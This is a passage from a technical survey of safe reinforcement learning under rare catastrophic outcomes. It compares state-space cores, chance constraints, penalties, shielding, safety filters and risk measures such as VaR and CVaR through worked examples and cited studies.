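| *brp*, file transfer with up to 1,000 retries | 261,323 states, 8 s | 1,437 states, 1 s | 1,336 states, under 1 s |
| *airplane*, one way, large recovery procedure | out of memory | 6 states, under 1 s | 6 states, under 1 s |
| *airplane*, with return trips | out of memory | out of time | 32 states, under 1 s |
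| *wlan*, two wireless stations | 345,000 states, 8 s | 345,000 states, 74 s | 35,998 states, 46 s |
| *cyclin*, control of the cell cycle (5 molecules) | 2.3 million states, 118 s | out of time | 36,613 states, 13 s |

The savings are large when most of the model describes repeated unlikely events. In *brp*, raising the retry limit from 10 to 1,000 increases the full model from 2,933 states to 261,323, but the core stays at about 1,437 because long runs of failed transmissions are so unlikely. In *wlan*, no states can be left out, and the search takes nine times as long as building the full model.

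Small cores were uncommon in the wider PRISM benchmark collection. Among the 117 models that were not one large loop, the best sampling rules produced cores with about 74% of the states on average, and for many families of models the cores included every state. Křetínský and Meggendorfer attribute this to the type of model, since most are abstract protocols that use chance only to break ties, so hardly any outcome is rare. They expect more savings in models with hardware failures, sensor noise and transmission errors, which is also where safety questions tend to come up.

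### Systems that run forever

The return flight in the table shows a limit of the approach. If the aeroplane keeps flying back and forth, a bit flip will eventually happen, and if recovery can fail, the aeroplane will eventually crash with probability 1. Every core must then contain at least part of the recovery procedure. The best policy also becomes meaningless over an infinite horizon, since crashing on purpose gives the same result as flying well.

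More generally, suppose the agent can get from any state in a group to any other with certainty. If it can reach one of them with probability at least ε, it can reach each of the others with at least that probability, so every ε-core contains the whole group. If the group includes every state in the model, the only ε-core is the full model.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer respond by limiting the number of steps. An n-step ε-core is a set of states that a run leaves within its first n steps with probability below ε, whatever the policy. If each round trip has a $10^{-10}$ chance of a bit flip and ε is one in a million, the analyst can leave out the recovery procedure for just under 10,000 round trips.

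The guarantee for an n-step core ends after step n, but the system may keep running. The core's stability is the highest probability of leaving it within N steps, as a function of N, for N larger than n. For *wlan*, the probability of leaving the 100-step core rises to about 1.7%, mostly between steps 200 and 400, and is still about 1.7% at 10,000 steps. For a smaller version of *cyclin*, it keeps rising and is about 5.5% after 500 additional steps.

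Křetínský and Meggendorfer regard both as good descriptions of long-run behaviour, and for ordinary purposes they are. In *cyclin*, a 200-step core with 7,769 states gave accurate bounds on a 1,000-step question in about 3 seconds, while the full model, with 431,101 states, took 62 seconds. But if leaving the core could mean a loss of a million, the *wlan* core would leave out an average loss of less than 1 per run over 100 steps and up to 17,000 over 10,000 steps. A designer who relies on an n-step core for safety therefore has to work out its stability over the whole time the system will be in use.

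### A limit on the region or on each state

An ε-core limits the probability of the whole excluded region, while the δ-significance criterion of the previous section applies to one state at a time. An experiment with the verification tool STAMINA shows how much the two can differ. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) analyses random processes that involve no choice of actions and may have infinitely many states. The tool estimates the probability of reaching each state as it explores, and stops wherever the estimate falls below a threshold. It replaces the unexplored states with one extra state that the process never leaves. The probability of the event in question in this reduced model is a lower bound on its true probability, and adding the probability of reaching the extra state gives an upper bound.

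One test was a genetic switch, a circuit inside a cell that can turn itself on by mistake. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the tool could only bound the probability of this failure within one cell cycle between 0 and about 70%. Each state at the edge was unlikely, but there were so many that together they held most of the probability. With a threshold of one in a billion, the tool explored 4,820 states and bounded the failure probability between 1.31% and 1.36%.

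An analyst who had used the first threshold and dropped the rest would have reported a failure probability of zero. Assuming the worst about the rest would have given 70%, which is far too high but makes it obvious that the threshold is unsuitable. *Approximation Techniques for Stochastic Analysis of Biological Systems* (2019) points out that the gap between the two bounds is exactly the probability that has collected in the extra state. An analyst can therefore safely use a per-state threshold to decide where to stop exploring, as long as they then check that total. Without that check, the threshold guarantees little, especially if one hazard is spread over many states.

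### When the model is unknown

All these calculations use exact transition probabilities, but a learning agent often has only a fixed set of past data. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar construction for this case. It learns a model from the data and marks a state-action pair as unknown if it can't guarantee that the model is accurate there. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives the worst possible reward, $-R_{\max}$, at every step.

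Kidambi and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the known part of the model, no policy's value in this pessimistic model is higher than its true value. It can be lower by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T}\right]$$

where T is the step at which the policy first enters the unknown region and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size. This plays the same part as εC: the first factor measures how bad the unknown region might be, and the second how likely the policy is to get there soon.

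An unknown region, by contrast, is not necessarily unlikely. An agent could perhaps enter it easily, and the penalty discourages that. The penalty also makes the agent give up good policies that pass through unfamiliar places. This loss seems moderate on standard tests, where MOReL achieved the best results in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

The protection still depends on the size of the penalty. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and γ = 0.99, the total penalty for entering HALT is about 100, far less than a one-off loss of a million. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the run when it enters the unknown region and gives a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. As with the truncated MDPs of the previous section, this is the worst case only if no reward is negative.

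An agent that can collect new data can estimate and bound the transition probabilities. However, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen transition of arbitrarily small probability. A guarantee over an infinite horizon is therefore impossible in general unless the analyst knows which transitions are possible, or knows a minimum probability for every possible transition.

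Kueffner and colleagues also found a mistake in most earlier methods of this type. These methods collect samples, calculate a range for the answer, and collect more if the range is too wide. They calculate each range at the full confidence level, as if it were the only one, which is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right. Kueffner and colleagues instead use ranges that hold at every sample size at once, and their method needs about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

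They assume that the analyst knows which transitions are possible. In the flight example, the model must include bit flips from the start. The analyst can then assume the worst about them even if no recorded flight has had one. If the model left them out, the flight records would be the same, but the calculation would give bit flips no weight.

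## Allowing unsafe states up to a fixed probability

Unlike assuming the worst, a chance constraint doesn't require the designer to know how bad the worst outcome is. The designer lists the unsafe states, chooses a limit p, and looks for the best policy among those that keep within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{the run ever enters an unsafe state}] \le p$$

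The limit applies to the probability that the chosen policy ever reaches an unsafe state. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) stresses that this probability has to cover the whole run. An older, weaker version limits the probability at each step separately. A robot with an independent 1% chance of being in an unsafe state at each of 100 steps meets a per-step limit of 1%, but about 63% of its runs include at least one unsafe state.

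People usually set p above zero so that the agent can earn more reward, as *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the two-route example, a limit of one in 100,000 lets the robot take route B and gain 0.01 per run. With a limit of one in two million, it can still take B on a randomly chosen half of its runs, which meets the limit exactly and gives an average return of about 1.005.

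### Limits on expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to unsafe steps and requires the expected total cost of a run to stay below a limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy can satisfy such a limit and still break the safety rules on every run. For example, if each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and the limit is an average of 1 per run, a policy that spends exactly one step of every run in an unsafe state is within the limit.

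*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves "zero constraint violation" throughout learning, meaning that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries keeps its expected cost within the limit. The agent may still enter unsafe states. The guarantee also requires a starting policy known to be strictly within the limit.

A strict enough cost limit implies a chance constraint. If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most p, the probability of having any unsafe step is also at most p. The reverse is false, because an agent that gets stuck in an unsafe state for 50 steps incurs 50 times the cost of one that passes through in one step, though the chance constraint counts each as one failed run. Because the cost limit is stricter, the best policy under the chance constraint earns at least as much reward as the best policy under the cost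 limit, as Chen and colleagues prove.

A limit on expected cost can account for severity, whereas a chance constraint counts a catastrophe and a scratch each as one unsafe run. If the designer assigns a cost of C to the catastrophe and 1 to the scratch, the limit applies to each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity.

Engineers can now train complicated robots under a chance constraint. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) present a method that handles both kinds of constraint, and use it to train a humanoid robot and a small drone that avoids collisions. They prove that if the first policy is safe, later ones will probably exceed the limit by no more than the bias in the agent's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the agent collects more runs. They acknowledge that their robot experiments don't meet all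 the proof's assumptions. Even if they did, an error of 0.01 may be tolerable when p is 5%, but would make a limit of one in a million meaningless.

### What the agent does with the permitted risk

A designer can consider severity when choosing p, but after that, severity affects the choice of policy only if the return also includes the loss. With p at one in 100,000, the robot takes route B however large C is, just as it does when the unsafe state is dropped. The limit allows an average loss of up to pC per run. When C is a million, this is 10, a thousand times what the robot gains by taking route B.

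Once the risk is within the limit, the agent also has no reason to reduce it further. As with dropping, the robot wouldn't accept a loss of even 0.001 per run to put a fence around the hazard on route B, although with a C of a million the fence would prevent an average loss of 1 per run.

An agent that is allowed some probability of failure may deliberately choose an action that always leads to an unsafe state. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example with two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always ends in an unsafe state. The second has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. The designer requires at least 25% of runs to be safe. Always choosing the second action would make 50% of runs safe, at an average cost of 1. The lowest-cost policy that meets the requirement instead chooses each action with equal probability,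 which reduces the average cost to 0.5 and the chance of a safe run to 25%.

Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target on 60% of runs while saving energy. The robot occasionally gave up on a delivery because a failed run used little energy, and it took a long, safe route on the other runs. They argue that giving up to save energy makes no sense if failure is irreversible. For example, an airline has no interest in the fuel it saves when an aeroplane crashes.

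Their solution is to minimise the cost of safe runs only. In the simulation, this reduced the average cost of a successful delivery from 21.8 to 19.7. In the one-step example, always trying becomes exactly as good as tossing the coin. The agent therefore no longer benefits from failing, but still has no incentive to be safer than the limit requires.

### How large a penalty has to be

Another approach is to subtract a penalty r whenever a run enters an unsafe state and let the agent maximise the expected return. If r equals the true severity C, the agent maximises the full expectation from the two-route example. Choosing r to keep the probability of failure below a given p is harder. Paternain and colleagues note that r and p have no simple relation, and that too much weight on safety can produce an agent that is safe only because it never completes its task.

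Chen and colleagues add that, in general, no fixed penalty is guaranteed to give the same policy as a chance constraint. In the two-route example, the robot always takes B if r is below the break-even point and always takes A if r is above it. At the break-even point, the robot has no preference between the routes, so no penalty makes it prefer the half-and-half policy that a limit of one in two million allows.

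Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examine how large the penalty for an accident must be when the permitted probability is tiny. In their example, a self-driving car learns to overtake. A run without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went, and a run with an accident returns −r. Accidents with probability p therefore lower the expected return by pr. If pr is negligible, the car may earn a higher expected return by driving recklessly and completing more manoeuvres. They conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p.

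They suggest $10^{-9}$ as a target for p, so r has to be far above a billion. Suppose the designer sets r to a million, and reckless driving would raise the average return by 0.2. The car would then drive recklessly at any accident probability up to 0.2 divided by a million, which is 200 times the target.

The value of r only has to exceed 1/p times the gain from taking the risk, so about 10,000 is enough on route B, even though 1/p is a million. But a designer seldom knows the largest possible gain in advance, and in the overtaking example it could be as much as 2.

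Such a large penalty makes learning very difficult. Many agents learn by policy gradient, which means that they run the current policy many times and use the returns to estimate which small change would improve it most. The estimate is only useful if the returns aren't too noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \;\ge\; (p-p^2)\,r^2 - 2p(1-p)\,r - (1-p)^2 \;\approx\; p\,r^2$$

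where R is the return of a run. With p at $10^{-9}$ and r at ten billion, the variance is about $10^{11}$, so the standard deviation is about 316,000. Ordinary runs differ from each other by 2 at most.

Suppose the car uses a million runs for each estimate. There is a 99.9% chance that none of them contains an accident, and the estimate then favours reckless driving as if accidents were impossible. A single accident lowers the average return by 10,000 and obscures everything else the car could have learned. To estimate the average return to within about 0.1, the car would need around ten trillion runs.

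A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the expected return, from each return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't help because the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They also note that the car has an accident only once in a billion runs on average. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the risk directly instead of estimating it from runs, as with the bit flips.

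Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address this by splitting the policy in two, so that the learned part is not responsible for safety. The learned part chooses "Desires": a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle. A planner that involves no learning then finds the path that best fits these choices, subject to hard constraints against leaving the road or coming close to the predicted position of another vehicle. The learned part can then be trained for comfort and progress, with no need for a huge penalty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this always ensures safety, but the planner is only as reliable as its predictions. If another driver does something unexpected more than once in a billion manoeuvres, the car could still miss the target.

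### The smallest penalty that makes an agent safe

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that guarantees a safe policy. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. This is stricter than a chance constraint because the agent has to reduce the risk as far as it can, however much reward it gives up.

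Their formula for the reward in unsafe states is

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; -(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\}$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D is the longest average time a run can take to end under any policy that is sure to end it. The controllability κ measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. Each pair of policies has a state from which their chances of ending safely differ most, and κ is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value makes every optimal policy safe if κ is above zero.

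In the two-route example, D is 1, the ordinary rewards differ by 0.01, and κ is one in a million. The formula gives a reward of −10,000, almost exactly the break-even point. If the policies differed in safety by one in a billion, it would give −10 million. The required penalty therefore grows as 1/κ, much as it grows as 1/p in the overtaking example.

In practice, the agent rarely knows κ. The algorithm in *ROSARL* uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has estimated so far as the penalty, which amounts to assuming that κ is 1. If outcomes are random, the agent slowly increases the penalty each time it enters an unsafe state, so it still has to learn from accidents. In a small grid world with lava, larger penalties also slowed learning. A related result in *Safe Value Functions* (2021) is that when it is possible to stay safe indefinitely, any large enough penalty makes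 the optimal controllers safe.

### Shielding

A shield enforces a limit by restricting the actions available to the agent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that enforces a chance constraint from the first training run. The designer must know the safety dynamics, which are the parts of the model that affect whether the agent reaches an unsafe state. The agent can learn everything else, including the rewards.

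Before training, the designer calculates the lowest achievable risk for every state:

$$\beta(s) = \min_{\pi}\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}[\text{reach an unsafe state from } s]$$

This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s under the policy that makes doing so least likely, and it is 1 if s is itself unsafe. The standard iterative method starts with an estimate that is too low and raises it towards the true value, so stopping early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a method that slightly overestimates the probability.

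During a run, each state comes with a safety level q, which is the amount of risk the agent may still take. It equals p at the start. At every step, the agent chooses an action a and assigns a level q(s′) to each possible next state s′, subject to two rules:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

So the average of the next levels can't exceed the current level, and no state can have a level below its lowest achievable risk.

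Suppose a robot has a level of 0.01, and an action leads to a corridor with probability 0.9 and to an icy ramp with probability 0.1. The lowest achievable risk is 0 in the corridor and 0.05 on the ramp. The action needs a level of at least 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the shield allows it. The robot can assign the remaining 0.005 to either place. For example, it could raise the ramp's level from 0.05 to 0.1 and take a faster way down. If the lowest achievable risk on the ramp were 0.2, the action would need a level of 0.02. The robot could then take it only some of the time, for example by choosing at random between it and an action with no risk.

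The two rules guarantee that the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed the starting level p, because the average safety level never rises and every unsafe state has a level of 1. This holds for any policy that chooses its actions from the current state and level, including an untrained one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all policies that satisfy the chance constraint. The guarantee applies to each run separately, so a thousand training runs with p at 1% could include about ten failures.

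They tested the shield on six tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In four grid worlds, the agent had to avoid bombs or lava. In a version of Pacman, it had to avoid a ghost while collecting coins. The designers left the coins out of the safety dynamics, which still had more than 100,000 states. The sixth task was to manage a data buffer, where "unsafe" only meant using the fast setting too often.

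The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, and earned the maximum reward or close to it in the grid worlds. It learned more slowly than an unrestricted agent, especially where the unrestricted agent could cross the lava directly. Two standard constrained methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward on every task. None of the limits would suit a catastrophic state, since a 0.1% chance of losing a million is still an average loss of 1,000 per run. The method would also work with a p of $10^{-9}$, but the safety dynamics would have to be accurate to about that precision.

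### Dividing the limit among the steps

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler rule. The agent has a task policy for earning reward and a backup policy solely for staying safe. The designer gives each step t a risk budget $p_t$, and the budgets add up to at most p. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below $p_t$, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

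For a run of 100 steps and a limit of 1%, the simplest choice is a budget of 0.01% per step. Each failure that occurs after the task policy has acted can be matched to the last action the policy took before it. The probability of failing after the action at step $t$, before the task policy acts again, is at most that step's budget, $p_t$, so these probabilities add up to at most 1% over all the steps.

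The published proof omits failures that happen before the task policy first acts. If the backup policy has a risk b from the starting state, the correct bound is b plus the sum of the budgets. If b is 0.2%, the designer should divide only 0.8% among the steps, which leaves 0.008% for each.

If the run has no fixed end, the budgets have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest

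$$p_t = \frac{6p}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}$$

where π is the number 3.14…, rather than a policy, and t starts at 0. With p at 1%, the budget is about 0.61% for the first step, 0.15% for the second and 0.006% for the tenth. From the 78th step on, it is below one in a million, so the task policy could no longer choose an action as risky as taking route B. An equal division is also stricter than necessary, because many actions use only a small part of their budget. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore describe a version that carries the unused risk forward.

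They compared their method with probabilistic shielding on four tasks, with the transition probabilities known in both cases.

| Task | Permitted unsafe runs | *RECREG*: return, unsafe runs | Probabilistic shielding: return, unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data buffer | 4% | −21.4, 4.9% | −26.0, 1.0% |
| Bridge over lava | 5% | 1.00, 0.0% | 0.93, 2.2% |
| Grid world with bombs | 1% | 26.3, 0.3% | 19.0, 1.5% |
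| Small Pacman | 1% | 0.995, 0.3% | 0.966, 0.7% |

The two results above the limit are within the margin of error. The agent received less reward with probabilistic shielding on all four tasks, even though in theory this method allows a better policy, since the agent can save its risk for where it is most useful. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the lower reward to the difficulty of choosing a safety level for every possible next state as well as an action.

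If the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities, the number of times it must visit each state and action grows with the inverse square of the budget, so a budget ten times smaller needs about a hundred times as much data.

### Ruling out catastrophe altogether

Some researchers reject any positive limit on the probability of catastrophic states. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They argue that a single violation would be unacceptable in applications such as driving and healthcare, and that constraints on expected cost still permit rare catastrophes. With a categorical rule, engineers and auditors also know exactly under which conditions the system is guaranteed not to fail.

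A common objection is that such strictness makes the agent perform badly. Oh and colleagues answer it with a theorem about safety filters, which replace unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. Let Ω* be the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever, with certainty, without failing. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every state that could follow it is in Ω*, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition. They prove that:

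- the agent never fails during training, whatever learning algorithm it uses;
- an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place;
- a policy that is optimal with the filter in place earns as much in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

This is because the filter doesn't change any policy that always stays in Ω*, so the agent can still find the best of these policies.

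The theorem assumes that Ω* contains at least one state and that training starts inside it. The transition probabilities and rewards must not change over time, the rewards must be bounded, and a perfect filter must exist. The theorem also makes comparisons only with policies that never fail. In the two-route example, the filter would always send the robot along route A. This does as well as the best perfectly safe policy, but 0.01 per run worse than route B, even if C is only 1.

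Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in two tasks. One filter simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop the car, and blocked the action if the attempt failed. With this filter, the car had no violations in training. The other filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method. With both filters, the car's final performance was at least as good as with the unfiltered methods.

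No such filter exists if Ω* is empty, which happens whenever every available action carries some risk, however small. If recovery from a bit flip can fail in the flight example, no state in flight belongs to Ω*, so the only perfectly safe policy is to stay on the ground.

Engineers often avoid this problem by assuming that disturbances have a maximum size. For example, a drone's filter might account for any gust up to 100 km/h. This bound is an exclusion threshold, because the model assigns stronger gusts a probability of zero. If a stronger gust occurs on one flight in ten million, the guarantee for a single flight is a chance constraint with p equal to one in ten million.

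The first calculation in probabilistic shielding can show whether the system can avoid unsafe states entirely. If β is zero at the starting state, the designer can set p to zero. If β is positive, every policy has a risk of at least β, and the designer has to decide whether the system is worth running at that risk. That decision depends on C.

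## Cutting off or averaging the worst outcomes

A chance constraint requires the designer to list the unsafe states. Another approach uses only the returns. The evaluator sorts a policy's possible runs from worst to best, then sets a floor on the worst returns, uses a single one of them, or averages them. These three methods can lead to opposite decisions about the same rare catastrophe.

### A cap set by probability

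The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed the agent in *Anti-Pascaline agent*, which caps outcomes at a level derived from a probability ε. Armstrong calls the approach unprincipled, but argues that it addresses the real source of Pascal's mugging, which is the combination of a huge utility with a tiny probability. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. In the two-route example it is the return.) The agent works as follows:

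1. It considers every policy it could adopt. Each policy settles all the decisions the agent will ever make, possibly with some randomness.
2. For each policy π, it finds a ceiling $k_\pi$, the lowest number that the utility reaches or exceeds with probability at most ε.
3. It finds a floor $\ell_\pi$, the highest number that the utility equals or falls below with probability at most ε.
4. It lowers any utility above the ceiling to the ceiling and raises any utility below the floor to the floor.
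5. It averages the capped utilities and adopts the policy with the highest average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\min\{k_\pi,\, \max\{\ell_\pi,\, u\}\}\right]$$

When ε is one in 100,000, route B's floor and ceiling are both 1.01, so its capped value is 1.01 for any C.

Because the cap depends on the policy, the same loss can count in full under one policy and not at all under another. Suppose C is a million. If the chance of disaster on route B is 0.99 in 100,000, the capped value is still 1.01. If the chance is 1.01 in 100,000, the floor drops to −C and the value falls to about −9. A 2% error in estimating the probability can therefore change the route's estimated value by about 10.

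The agent makes a single choice that covers its whole future, whereas short-sighted subagents that cap each decision separately can behave quite differently. The single choice has an advantage when the agent has to design a successor that will act after learning a fact with no bearing on utility, such as the colour of a passing car. Armstrong proves that the agent will build a copy of itself, except that the copy may break ties differently.

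### Wrong probabilities or wrong utilities

One commenter on the post objected that the cap only covers up a mistake made elsewhere. Suppose an outcome has a utility of 4/ε, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility for a chance of ε/2 of getting it. The expected gain is 2, before subtracting the 1 given up, but the chance is smaller than ε, so the cap removes this gain and the agent declines. In standard decision theory, utilities are supposed to represent these choices. A utility of 4/ε means that a chance of ε/2 is worth giving up as much as 2 units. Someone who is glad that the agent declines must either distrust its probabilities or not really hold the values in the utility function. The commenter advised correcting the probabilities or the utility function, whichever is wrong.

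Armstrong answered that people don't have utility functions. They have desires, moral sentiments and preferences about their own preferences, which a designer has to translate into numbers. Wanting to treat the happiness of similar beings alike, for example, leads to a utility with no upper limit. People's values are fairly solid for everyday events but much more tentative in extreme cases. The cap lets the designer keep the simple utility function up to the point where mugging becomes possible. Armstrong also denied that the cap makes the agent's preferences inconsistent, because once the agent has chosen a policy, it just maximises the capped utility.

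This reply is more convincing for astronomical gains than for ordinary catastrophes. Few people have firm views on the worth of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but the owner of a delivery robot can probably say how bad a burnt-down warehouse would be. If the loss is 20,000 and the chance of a fire is one in a million, route B is worth 0.99 and the robot should take route A, but with the cap it takes B. An owner who doubts that probability would do better to revise it than to cap the loss.

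### Value at risk

Apart from borderline cases, the floor in Armstrong's design is the policy's value at risk, or VaR, a measure that also shapes the capital requirements for banks. Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, define it for a return R and a probability α as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \inf\{\lambda : \Pr[R \le \lambda] \ge \alpha\}$$

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the lowest value λ for which the chance of a return at or below λ is at least α. When α is one in 100,000, the VaR is 1.00 for route A and 1.01 for route B. When α is one in a million or less, the VaR of route B is −C.

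VaR is a single point of the distribution, whereas the capped expectation depends on all the returns between the floor and the ceiling. Suppose a third route returns 2.00 on half its runs and 0.90 on the other half. Its capped value is 1.45, so Armstrong's agent would prefer it to both A and B. Its VaR is 0.90, so an agent that maximises VaR would avoid it.

Xia and Pan prove that a policy's VaR is above λ exactly when the probability of a return of λ or less is below α. Requiring a VaR above λ is therefore a chance constraint in which "unsafe" means a return of λ or less.

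Maximising VaR is hard because the agent can't plan one step at a time. In ordinary planning, the value of a state is the reward now plus the average value of the states that may come next. VaR doesn't add up in this way, since it depends on the distribution of whole runs. Xia and Pan get round this by turning the problem into a series of easier ones:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its VaR, λ.
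2. Find the policy that makes a return of λ or less as unlikely as possible. This is an ordinary planning problem if each state also records how much reward the agent still needs.
3. If the new probability is below α, the new policy has a higher VaR, so repeat the process with it. Otherwise, the current policy is the best one.

If the agent has already lost so much that it can't get above λ, the second step leaves it no reason to limit the damage, because a return just short of λ and a return of −C count the same.

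### Averaging over the worst runs

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_q(R)\, dq$$

Suppose C is 1,000, α is one in 10,000, and the robot takes route B 100 million times. The worst 10,000 runs consist of about 100 catastrophes and 9,900 ordinary runs that return 1.01. Their average is

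$$\frac{100 \times (-1{,}000) + 9{,}900 \times 1.01}{10{,}000} \approx -9$$

This is what route B would be worth on average if its chance of disaster were one in a hundred instead of one in a million. When the probability of catastrophe is below α, CVaR in effect divides it by α. The table compares the criteria for three severities. When C is 0, the robot merely earns nothing on the bad run.

| Value of route B (route A is always 1.00) | C = 0 | C = 1,000 | C = 1,000,000 |
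|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1.010, take B | 1.009, take B | 0.010, take A |
| Capped expectation, ε = one in 100,000 | 1.010, take B | 1.010, take B | 1.010, take B |
| VaR, α = one in 100,000 | 1.010, take B | 1.010, take B | 1.010, take B |
| CVaR, worst one in 10 | 1.010, take B | 0.99999, take A | −9.0, take A |
| CVaR, worst one in 10,000 | 0.9999, take A | −9.0, take A | −9,999, take A |

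When C is 1,000, route B has the higher expected return, by about 0.009. Expected return is the right measure for an owner who will make millions of deliveries and can cover the occasional loss from the proceeds. An owner who uses VaR or the capped expectation is choosing to ignore any outcome less likely than one in 100,000, however bad it is. An owner who uses CVaR over the worst one in 10,000 runs gives no weight to the extra 0.01 that route B earns on the other 9,999. This owner would choose route A even if the worst possible result were a delivery that earned nothing.

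CVaR accounts for severity and changes smoothly as the chance of disaster rises, without the sudden drop at ε. The agent's caution depends on α. The break-even severity is 9,999 when α is 1, which makes CVaR the ordinary average, and about 999 when α is 0.1.

CVaR also depends on whole runs. The classical solution is to add a continuous variable to the state, but this can leave the agent with very sparse rewards, according to Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. They redefine the problem so that the agent receives an informative reward at every step.

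*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that an agent learning from sampled runs uses only the worst fraction α of them, so it learns nothing from the runs that went well. With α at one in 10,000, a million runs on route B leave only 100 to learn from. There is also a 37% chance that none of the million runs includes the catastrophe, in which case the estimated CVaR is 1.01 and the agent takes route B.

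### When rare gains dominate the average

The case for discounting rare outcomes is strongest when a few lucky runs raise the average and nearly all the others end in ruin. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of this kind. An agent starts with 100 and in each round bets a fraction f of its wealth on a fair coin. It gains 50% of the stake on heads and loses 40% on tails. The stake grows by 5% on average, so the expected wealth after T rounds is $100(1+0.05f)^T$. An agent that maximises this expectation bets everything in every round.

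After two such rounds, the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36, with equal probability. The average is 110.25, but only one of the four results is above 100. One head and one tail multiply the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run it loses about 5% per round. After 1,000 rounds, the expected wealth is about $10^{23}$, but the agent needs at least 558 heads to finish ahead, which happens in about one run in 7,000. In most of the other runs, it has almost nothing left.

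Armstrong's cap would help here. With ε set to one in 100,000, the cap is about 600,000. Betting everything for 1,000 rounds then has a capped value of only about 10, so the agent would keep its original 100.

Baumann and colleagues offer a different solution. They call a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over time along a single run:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_t^{(j)} \;=\; \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} r_\tau^{(i)}$$

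where $r_t^{(j)}$ is the reward at step t of run j. In the coin game the two averages differ, and someone who has only one agent will experience the one on the right. An ergodicity transformation is a function h of the accumulated return, chosen so that the changes in h from step to step are ergodic. The agent then maximises the expected change in h.

For the coin game, h is the logarithm. Each round multiplies the agent's wealth, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so each round adds an independent amount with the same average and spread. The expected change per round is

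$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+0.5f) + \log(1-0.4f)\right]$$

which is highest when f is 0.25. An agent that bets a quarter of its wealth gains about 0.6% per round in a typical run and has about 50,000 after 1,000 rounds.

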